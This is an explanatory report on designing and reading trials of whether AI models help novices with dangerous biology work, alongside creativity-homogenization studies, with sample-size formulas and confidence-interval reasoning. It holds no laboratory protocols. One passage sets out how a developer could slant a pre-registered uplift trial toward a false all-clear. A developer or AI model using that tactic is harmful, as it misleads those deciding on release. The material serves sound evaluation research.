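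MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's dangers may depend on fewer than ten experts. The criticism is fair, especially for chemistry. The ratings also describe a version of the model that Anthropic replaced in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The same card shows how imprecise scoring can be mistaken for a finding. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were not, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, since the best team without a plant disease expert beat one of the teams with an expert on every measure.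 But graders would also struggle to separate the groups if their scores were unreliable, and five teams is a very small sample. Adding a few plans of known quality, some sound and some with a deliberate fatal error, would show whether the graders could detect a real difference.

Even a perfect count of the fatal errors in a written plan is an uncertain guide to what would happen in a laboratory. Anthropic points out that the virology procedure is hard even for experts with a flawless protocol, so a good plan can make the danger look greater than it is. A flawed plan can also make it look smaller, because people notice some of their mistakes as they work and try again, perhaps with the chatbot's help. Graders can record whether someone carrying out the plan would notice each fatal error and how long it would take to fix, since an error that shows up within an hour offers much less protection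 than one that stays hidden until the end.

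## Choosing the main outcome and the sample size

Researchers can have participants do safe laboratory work and check what they produce, rather than grade written plans. But many participants produce nothing that works, so the choice of outcome and the number of participants matter much more than in a writing trial.

In a writing trial, nearly everyone hands in something that graders can mark. A poor press release in Noy and Zhang's experiment still earned a grade from 1 to 7, so a slightly better one raised the average. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

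n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a benefit, and the 1.282 from wanting a 90% chance of detecting the effect. For the 0.45 SD gain that Noy and Zhang found, the formula gives 85 people per arm.

Recording only whether people succeed or fail gives less information about each person than recording how far they got. If 93% of the control arm fails, someone who gave up on the second day counts the same as someone who was one mistake short of finishing. This loss of information is a floor effect. Writing studies with a yes-or-no outcome have a similar problem. The résumé experiment recorded whether people got a job, and its estimate was imprecise even with almost half a million participants.

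### The 2025 wet-lab trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet-only control arm. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters.

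Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The researchers used low-risk materials and made sure the tasks did not form a usable procedure when combined.

A trial's primary outcome is the one result that researchers name in advance as the test of its question. Active Site chose success at all three "core" tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as its primary outcome because someone who failed at any of them could not build a virus.

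As Hong and colleagues describe, participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the staff who tested them didn't know which participants had used AI. The main analysis included all 153 participants, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
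|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

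None of these differences was statistically significant. On the primary outcome, five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm finished. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI made people worse at the whole sequence or that it made no difference. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, since the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio is 2.62.

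The cell culture task gives the best sign that AI helped. Half of the AI arm had succeeded within 31 days of the task opening, while the control arm took 45 days to reach the same point. The AI arm averaged about six fewer days without a success (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days), counting people who never succeeded. This difference was statistically significant, although the difference in final success rates was not. Recording when people succeed, as well as whether they do, gets more information from the same participants. It also avoids the flaw in the Copilot trial, whose average times left out everyone who failed to finish.

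The participants were not very impressed by the AI. Those in both arms named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

### How many people the trial needed

When the outcome is success or failure, the number of people needed in each arm is about

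n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% and 40.4% on the primary outcome. The formula gives 72.2, so 73 people per arm, and their own calculation came to about 75. They recruited enough people for the trial they expected to run, but far too few for the one they got.

| Assumption | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per arm |
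|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 |
| Median forecaster | 12% | 27% | 116 |
| Median forecast of superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 279 |
| A doubling of the control arm's actual rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 |

The first and last rows both describe an AI that roughly doubles success. The last needs almost five times as many people because doubling a low success rate produces a much smaller gap in percentage points. Raising the power to the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would increase the required sample size from 347 to 438. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial, at its actual size, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

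The forecasts in the table come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Before the trial's results were known, they surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Most expected too many successes in both arms. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. Experts may forget how hard a routine procedure is for a beginner, so researchers shouldn't rely on their forecasts to decide how many people to recruit.

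The control arm's expected success rate was close to the actual rate for cell culture (53% expected, 55% actual), but far too high for molecular cloning (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and virus production (42% expected, 12% actual). Hong and colleagues say that pilot testing had made the last two tasks look easier than they were. Small pilots also give imprecise estimates. If two out of ten people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 51%. Planning for a rate near the bottom of that range is more cautious.

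The time limit also kept success rates low. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. By the time half of the control arm had done so, only about eight days remained. Some participants who failed at virus production may have run out of time, which would matter less to an attacker with no deadline.

A trial with 347 people per arm would be four and a half times as large as the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR (2026). But the 2025 trial measured the success rate of novices without AI, which makes the next trial easier to plan. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Detecting that gain from a starting rate of 6.6% would take 88 people per arm, slightly more than in 2025. A repeat of about the same size could therefore detect a large improvement in the models, but it would miss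 a doubling of the success rate more often than not.

### A ten-person pilot

Earlier wet-lab trials were very small. A comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with eight people and a pilot by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, which randomly split ten employees with no laboratory experience into two equal groups. One group had the internet, and the other had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone had two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

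| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, with the product confirmed by an instrument | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The threefold difference in the first row could be due to chance. If the AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, at least three of those four would land in the AI group 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a split as extreme as 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 would be statistically significant, even on a one-sided test. The result also depends on the choice of outcome, since the gap shrinks from two people to one when everyone gets a second try. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

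The first of the Los Alamos researchers' two lessons about choosing a task is to pick one that hardly anyone in the control arm can finish, because if most people succeed without AI, there is little room for it to help. Whether this works depends on how the AI changes the success rate. If it adds 10 percentage points, a low starting rate is an advantage, since detecting a rise from 1% to 11% takes 93 people per arm, while detecting one from 45% to 55% takes 424. But if the AI only multiplies a low rate by a modest amount, or if the task defeats people even with AI, there will be too few successes to compare, which was the problem in the larger trial. Researchers don't know beforehand which will happen, so when they choose a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, they are betting that the AI will help a lot.

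As their second lesson, they recommend reducing the risk by dividing the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous segment. A participant whose cells died in the first week could then receive healthy ones and continue to the next segment. This is less realistic, because nobody would give a real attacker replacements, but every participant provides information about every segment.

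The researchers also argue that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, and that detailed observation of how people use AI should matter as much as numbers. Close observation was the most useful product of a ten-person pilot. In preparatory sessions, for example, an earlier version of the chatbot kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. But observation cannot show how often such a problem changes the result, and anyone deciding whether to release a model needs at least a rough estimate of that.

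### Small gains on every step

Suppose a project has five steps, people have a 50% chance of completing each one, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. A 10-point gain at each step therefore makes completing the whole project about 2.5 times as likely.

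Researchers can measure this gain in three ways, which need very different numbers of people:

| What the researchers record | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each person completes all five steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 404 |
| Average steps completed before the first failure | 0.97 | 1.38 | 205 |
| Average steps completed when everyone attempts all five | 2.5 | 3.0 | 84 |

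Measuring how far each person gets halves the required sample size, because it separates people who failed early from those who failed late. Letting everyone attempt every step reduces it to about a fifth, which is a strong reason to use the segments that the Los Alamos researchers recommend.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is optimistic because successes cluster in the same people, just as mistakes do in written plans. If success on any two steps had a correlation of 0.3, the last row would require 185 people per arm instead of 84, though the reduction in sample size would still be large.

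Clustering of this kind also changes how much a gain on each step matters. In the wet-lab trial's control arm, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of people completed all three. This is partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try virus production, and probably partly because capable people did well at everything. In the extreme case where the same people passed every step, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 60% would also raise full success from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2.5. To work out the effect on a whole project from the effects on its steps, researchers therefore also need to know how strongly success on different steps is correlated, which requires having the same people attempt all of them.

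### Measuring partial progress

To allow for partial credit, Hong and colleagues chose a milestone in advance for each of the four main tasks. A larger share of people with AI than without it reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 65%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%), while the share was 13% in both arms for virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant. The floor effect remained because the milestones came late in the tasks, and most people missed them in all but cell culture.

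The researchers then divided the four tasks into 22 steps, with starting the task as the first step of each. The AI arm was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning, which was the only one that counted as success in that task. Using a statistical model of how far each person got, they estimated the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps involve the same people and nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third. A lead at the start therefore tends to carry through to the end. As in RAND's cyber trial, gains on the early steps may also partly reflect motivation rather than skill. A better measure would give little weight to starting a task and more to the steps where people without AI usually get stuck.

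Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a model where the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people completed all three with AI than without it, because the estimate also reflects the AI group's better results on most individual tasks.

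Pooling the tasks is a sensible use of scarce data, and 1.42 is probably a better guess at the effect of mid-2025 models on a single task than the 0.79 from the primary outcome. But the pooled estimate depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one help to estimate the effect on another. Cell culture had many successes and molecular cloning had few, and the models seem to have helped with one but not the other, so an average over both may not describe the effect on either. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

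Some participants can score zero even when a trial gives partial credit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, with no laboratory work, in which novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Experts had identified 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but some submissions still scored zero. Fewer submissions from the Beam group scored above zero, and the group's best score was lower. Reflection reads this as a sign that Beam gave less help. In a small sample, though, one or two people who would have written nothing useful with either model could have changed the result. An average score also would not show whether a group had many mediocre plans or one good plan and several zeros. Researchers should report the share of zeros separately from the scores of everyone else.

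### Deciding before seeing the results

Researchers who looked at the data before choosing among five tasks, four milestones and 22 steps could nearly always find a measure on which AI appeared to help. The cell culture result, for example, becomes statistically significant if the analysis covers only the 128 people who attended regularly (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues planned this comparison as a supporting analysis and report it as one. It would be a poor main result because regular attenders selected themselves, even though each arm kept the same number.

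An outcome can also be slanted toward finding no uplift, even when it is named in advance. A developer who wants to release a model could pre-register a task so hard that almost everyone will fail, recruit 70 people per arm, and truthfully report no significant uplift. There is no sign that anyone did this in the 2025 trial, whose planners expected far more successes. But readers should ask how small an effect a trial could have detected if success rates were low, and researchers should publish that calculation before they start.

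Some changes during a trial are harmless. After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants' limited supplies made the original unrealistic. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one that works better with small numbers. They made both changes before they knew which results came from which arm, so they could not have chosen them to favor either arm.

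Researchers could use the same principle to prepare for a floor effect. They could write down a rule that if fewer than 10% of all participants complete the whole project, the primary outcome becomes the number of steps each person completes. The rule depends only on the completion rate for both arms combined, so it is not affected by which arm is ahead. In the 2025 trial, 9 of 153 participants (5.9%) completed the whole project, so the rule would have applied.

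For a trial with fewer than a few hundred people per arm, it is usually better to make progress the primary outcome from the start. Researchers should have everyone attempt each step and still report how many people completed the whole project, with a confidence interval. The main objection is that progress, like the average score of a plan, can rise without anyone becoming able to do harm. That may be roughly what happened in molecular cloning, where people with AI led at every step but the last. Researchers should therefore also report the result at each step, so that readers can see whether the AI helped at the steps that mattered.

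### What the transcripts showed

Step measures depend on accurate records, and one of the trial's steps turned out to be misleading. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the AI arm's chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right materials for molecular cloning from a set the researchers had supplied. People could do this part entirely on a computer, and a chatbot ought to be especially useful for such a task.

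By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if 44 people had chosen the right materials and then failed at the lab work, which would be strong evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was holding novices back.

But many of the 56 had requested several options at once, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials, including the four already marked wrong in the original count. Another four had the right materials but used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people, rather than 56, who could have succeeded at the bench.

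The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The others might not have reached 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis greatly weakens the claim that novices failed mainly because text cannot teach manual skill, since many had failed before manual skill could make a difference.

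The models' advice was often the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request sooner than people without it, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models made several serious mistakes and gave worse advice when people worded their questions poorly. They report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle such questions better.

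By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen and used them correctly, and 41% had then succeeded at the laboratory work, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The AI arm's success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people who chose wrongly were as good at laboratory work as those who chose correctly. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and virus production had a success rate of just 18% even with AI. Still, a model that helped people avoid this one mistake could turn the trial's one negative task result into a clear gain, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of what novices could do with current models.

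The reanalysis also shows that the score for a step should measure the ability being tested. Researchers needed to know whether participants could identify the right materials, but they recorded whether a request included them, so a participant who ordered everything on the list would have passed. Limiting the number of items in each request, or scoring what people used instead of what they ordered, would have revealed the problem during the trial.

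## Measuring rare successes and similar outputs

In the 2025 wet-lab trial, many novices failed molecular cloning in the same way, by using the wrong materials. A success rate doesn't show whether people failed alike, and an average score shows little about the few who do exceptionally well. Shared failures and exceptional performance both matter when assessing danger, because one success may be enough to cause a disaster. Creative studies have measured similarity more carefully than dangerous-capability trials have.

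### The short-story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. The study randomly assigned writers to work without AI, with the option to request one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option to request up to five. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas, which were three sentences long. At least one idea was requested by 82 of 100 writers in the one-idea arm and 93 of 98 in the five-idea arm. The analysis kept everyone in the AI arms, including those who never requested an idea, but left out three control writers who admitted using AI.

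A separate group of 600 evaluators each read six stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI. They rated each story's novelty and its usefulness, which here meant how suitable and publishable it was.

| Compared with no AI | Up to one idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the arm's other stories (out of 100) | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

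As in several other writing trials, the weaker participants gained most. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5% among low scorers, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

The AI arms' stories were rated as more novel even though they were more alike. Many writers received much the same idea, which was new to each of them, and an evaluator who reads six stories cannot tell that a plot keeps recurring in the other 287. Even good raters will miss this similarity if they score one piece at a time.

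Scores in the control arm spanned only 8.1 of the 100 possible points, so an increase of 0.87 points is larger than it looks. Judging by its standard error, the increase is about 0.55 SD.

### How researchers compute similarity

The simplest measures count shared words. Jaccard similarity, which *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "The captain found a hidden island" and "The captain lost a hidden treasure" share four of their eight distinct words, so they score 0.5. "A sailor discovered secret land" is closer in meaning to the first sentence but shares only one of ten distinct words with it, so that pair scores 0.1.

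To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1.

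Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its arm. Other researchers compare every pair of texts and average the results. This gives lower similarity scores, because individual quirks cancel out in an average embedding and a story therefore resembles the average more than it resembles another single story. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, used both methods in a modified replication of the story experiment. Their control arm scored 90.6 by the first method and 82.7 by the second.

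Similarity scores also depend on the task. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a student trial in which the average similarity was 0.79 for essays on the same prompt but 0.16 for essays on different topics. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a control arm that did the same task.

Comparing pairs can also make a sample seem larger than it is. Thirty-two stories form 496 pairs, but they come from only 32 people, and one unusual story affects 31 of the pairs. If researchers treat the pairs as independent, the confidence interval will be much too narrow. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) avoids this by leaving out one participant at a time and measuring how much the group's average similarity changes.

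### What makes the results more or less alike

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, estimates that AI help lowers the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 SD (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). This estimate is based on only six comparisons with 1,017 participants. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on how people get and use the help.

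In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, all ideas on a given topic came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented personas, which made the plots more varied. They offered some of these to about two-thirds of their 97 writers. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, stories by people offered one plot were 0.49 points less similar than the control arm's (the confidence interval for the change in similarity was roughly −1.5 to +0.5). An increase in similarity as large as 0.87 points is therefore unlikely. But no arm received plots from the original prompt, so the trial did not directly test whether the personas explain the different result.

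Jo and Raghavan let people use AI more freely. In two trials, 600 people wrote a short story or a product pitch, half of them with a chatbot. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings. The AI's first drafts were much more alike than the texts people submitted, so editing restored much of the variety. Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied, but not as varied as pitches written without AI. For the stories, the difference in embeddings remained in the final version but the difference in shared wording had almost disappeared, so a trial that measured only shared wording would have found little effect.

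The number of assistants may matter too. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) found that essay writers with two AI assistants in different roles kept a wider range of ideas than writers with one.

Researchers can also measure the similarity of a model's own output, which is far cheaper. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, took 50 outputs per task from each of three models and compared them with people's stories, slogans and ideas for using everyday objects. Every model was less varied than people on every kind of task. Azad and Baten estimate the chance that a user's idea overlaps with at least one of X other users' ideas, beyond the overlap expected among people without AI, as

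1 − e^(−XΔ)

where Δ is how much more alike the model's outputs are than people's. For slogans by GPT-5.4, Δ was 0.331, so the formula gives 96% with ten other users. That figure is hard to interpret, because the formula treats a difference in similarity scores as a probability. Two slogans can have similar embeddings without duplicating each other. The method is more useful for comparing models or prompts than for forecasting how often ideas will coincide.

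### Fixation on an example

Designers who see an example tend to copy its features, a habit known as design fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator helps people break away from an example. They gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could. Everyone saw the same example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A randomly chosen third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the 2023 image generator Midjourney.

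Two raters counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch. Based on the study's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of them without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Midjourney therefore increased copying compared with no help, but there is little evidence that it did so more than image search. The paper also reports fewer, less varied and less original ideas with Midjourney, but the evidence for this is weaker.

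The participants' prompts may be one reason for the copying. About 44% of the prompts reused words from the written brief, and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots much like the example. Some participants avoided copying the robot but then copied other images Midjourney showed them. One asked for a "goddess" and then drew several similar women's faces. These sketches scored low on fixation because the score measured only resemblance to the robot. Researchers who compare work with a single reference can miss people converging on something else.

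### Two essay studies that seem to disagree

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 existing student essays in three ways, and GPT-5 scored the results. When GPT-5-mini was told simply to improve the essay, average quality rose from 2.69 to 4.55 out of 6. The SD of scores for cohesion, or how well the parts connect, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12, which left them almost equal. The 34 essays with the most original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 on originality.

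Other qualities became more varied, including the range of viewpoints. Asking for a stronger argument and counterarguments increased the variation in depth of argument, while the two vaguer instructions reduced it.

The student trial, by contrast, found no homogenization. It randomly chose which of 211 undergraduates could use AI, and which were forbidden to, while they learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay. Average similarity was 0.788 in the control arm and only 0.003 higher in the AI arm. AI-detection software flagged 6.6% of the control arm's text as AI-written, and 22 percentage points more in the AI arm. The control figure is not an estimate of contamination, because it could reflect hidden AI use, false alarms, or students who naturally write like a chatbot.

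These results are compatible. Inoshita and colleagues had AI rewrite every essay. They did not run a trial with people, so no student could reject a change. In the student trial, about 30% of the AI arm never used the chatbot they were given, and its most common use was explaining concepts. The studies also measured different properties, and two equally cohesive essays can have completely different content. The trial's paper suggests that open-ended essay questions may have preserved variety, but Doshi and Hauser's story task was at least as open-ended. The amount of AI text in the final essays seems a better explanation.

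### How an average can mislead about danger

None of these studies tested dangerous work. The rest of this section applies their lessons to danger by reasoning, with invented numbers.

Suppose a harmful task requires a score 3 SD above the control arm's average, and scores follow a bell curve. AI raises the average by 0.4 SD in every case below, but its effect on the spread differs:

| | Average | Spread (SD) | Share who pass | Passes per 100,000 people |
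|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 1.0 | 0.135% | 135 |
| AI leaves the spread unchanged | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.47% | 466 |
| AI narrows the spread | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.058% | 58 |
| AI widens the spread | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 1,513 |

The same average uplift can multiply the number of dangerous people by 11 or cut it by more than half, depending on the spread of scores. The effect also depends on the threshold for counting someone as dangerous. With the narrower spread, AI increases the share of people who score above any threshold below 2 SD and reduces the share who score above any higher threshold.

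In real trials, the spread narrowed for cohesion in the rewritten essays and widened in the Boston Consulting Group trial. In the student trial, AI improved test scores mainly in the middle of the range and barely changed the extremes, although a five-question test can hardly distinguish good students from exceptional ones.

A narrower spread of results gives little reassurance about attackers. If the spread narrows because AI makes the best people do worse, a skilled attacker can ignore the AI and do as well as before. Trial participants may not ignore it if they feel obliged to use a tool they have been given.

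### When many people try

Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If all 100 follow the same AI-written plan, and it has a 1% chance of being sound, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. Between these extremes, it depends on how many different approaches people try:

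| Different approaches among 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

In every row, the expected number of successes is one. When all attempts share a single approach, there is a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of a hundred, so similar attempts make disaster less likely but potentially far worse.

AI could therefore help each person while making it less likely that anyone succeeds. If it doubled everyone's chance of success from 1% to 2% but reduced the number of approaches from 100 to 10, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to 18%. A trial that reported only the risk ratio of 2 would not show this drop.

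Relying on such protection would be unwise. People who fail can change their approach, and those who want to avoid detection have a reason to do something unusual. A shared flaw can also disappear for everyone at once when a better model comes out, as reportedly happened with the bad advice about cloning materials in the wet-lab trial.

Similar wording also doesn't show that two plans share a flaw, since plans that look different can contain the same fatal error and nearly identical plans can differ in the one step that matters. Researchers can ask experts to list each plan's fatal errors, then calculate the Jaccard similarity between each pair of lists. If one plan fails at steps 3 and 7 and another at steps 3, 7 and 9, they share two of three errors and score 0.67. A higher average score in the AI arm than in the control arm would suggest that AI makes people fail in the same way.

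### What a trial of 150 people can estimate

With 75 people in each arm, some of these quantities are within reach and others are not:

| Quantity | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| Average score | The effect to within about 0.32 SD either way |
| Spread of scores | Large changes only |
| Similarity of texts or errors | Moderate differences between the arms |
| A success rate well below 1% | Almost nothing |
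| Chance of at least one success among many attackers | Nothing without further assumptions |

If 0.47% of people with AI could pass the high bar, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 75 did. If none passed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 4%. Reliably distinguishing 0.47% from the control arm's 0.135% would take about 4,700 people per arm.

Researchers could instead estimate the average and spread of scores and use a bell curve to calculate how many people would pass. But small errors in the spread would cause large errors in that estimate. If the spread in the AI arm appeared to be 0.8 times that in the control arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.0. Even if the average were known exactly, the share who pass could range from 0.002% to 0.47%, a nearly 200-fold difference. Researchers also could not use the trial to check whether scores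 still follow a bell curve so far from the average.

When an AI can finish a task by itself on a computer, researchers can run the AI thousands of times and count the rare successes. They can't do this for work that people must do by hand. Experts instead have to estimate how many people might try, how varied their approaches would be and how quickly they would learn from failure. Their estimates will differ, so researchers should publish the chance of at least one success under several sets of assumptions and show which assumption changes that chance most.

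## Reading a result before a safety decision

After a trial, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The confidence interval is often wide enough to support opposite decisions. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, the risk ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with the AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

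### Naming the largest tolerable uplift

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. In a non-inferiority trial, they state in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and approve the cheaper drug only if the whole confidence interval is better than that limit. An uplift trial can use the same rule, as a one-sided version of equivalence testing. The upper end of the interval must lie below the largest uplift the researchers would tolerate. The lower end doesn't matter, because the safety concern is that the AI might help attackers, not that it might hinder them.

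The wet-lab trial passes with a limit of 3, because its upper bound of 2.62 is below 3, but it fails with a limit of 2. Failing means only that the trial cannot rule out a doubling of anyone's chances, and it isn't evidence that AI caused one.

The answer also depends on how much risk of a mistaken all-clear the researchers accept. Recalculating the interval by the method that Hong and colleagues used gives:

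| Accepted risk of wrongly ruling out the limit | Interval used | Upper end | Rules out 2? | Rules out 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2.2 | No | Yes |
| 2.5% | 95% | 2.62 | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | 99% | 3.6 | No | No |

This table helps settle a disagreement about statistical thresholds. The strict p-value threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend makes danger harder to detect in an ordinary trial. Under the non-inferiority rule, the trial must show that the uplift is small, so a strict threshold is the cautious choice because it makes a false all-clear less likely, although it requires more participants.

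Even with a limit of 3, the result passes only narrowly. If one more person with AI had completed the tasks, each arm would have had five successes and the 95% interval would have reached about 3.1, above the limit.

Nobody had set either limit beforehand. Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which tests whether AI helps. Anyone who picks a limit of 3 after seeing 2.62 already knows the result will pass. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, which would make a later switch easy to spot. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* appropriately claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial's pooled estimate, which combines results from several tasks, also fails a limit of 2.

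Anthropic set a threshold of 1.8 fatal errors in advance for its April 2026 virology trial, but compared it with the average. A non-inferiority analysis would have used the more worrying end of the confidence interval instead. The difference matters because only 12 people used the model, so the average is imprecise.

A trial passes this test more easily if it is run carelessly and many people in the AI arm don't use AI. Suppose AI triples the success rate of people who use it, but only half of the AI arm does. The measured ratio will be about 2, and a large enough trial would then rule out a tripling even though AI did triple the success rate among users. Researchers should therefore apply the limit to the effect of using AI as well as the effect of being assigned to it.

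### Choosing the limit and the sample size

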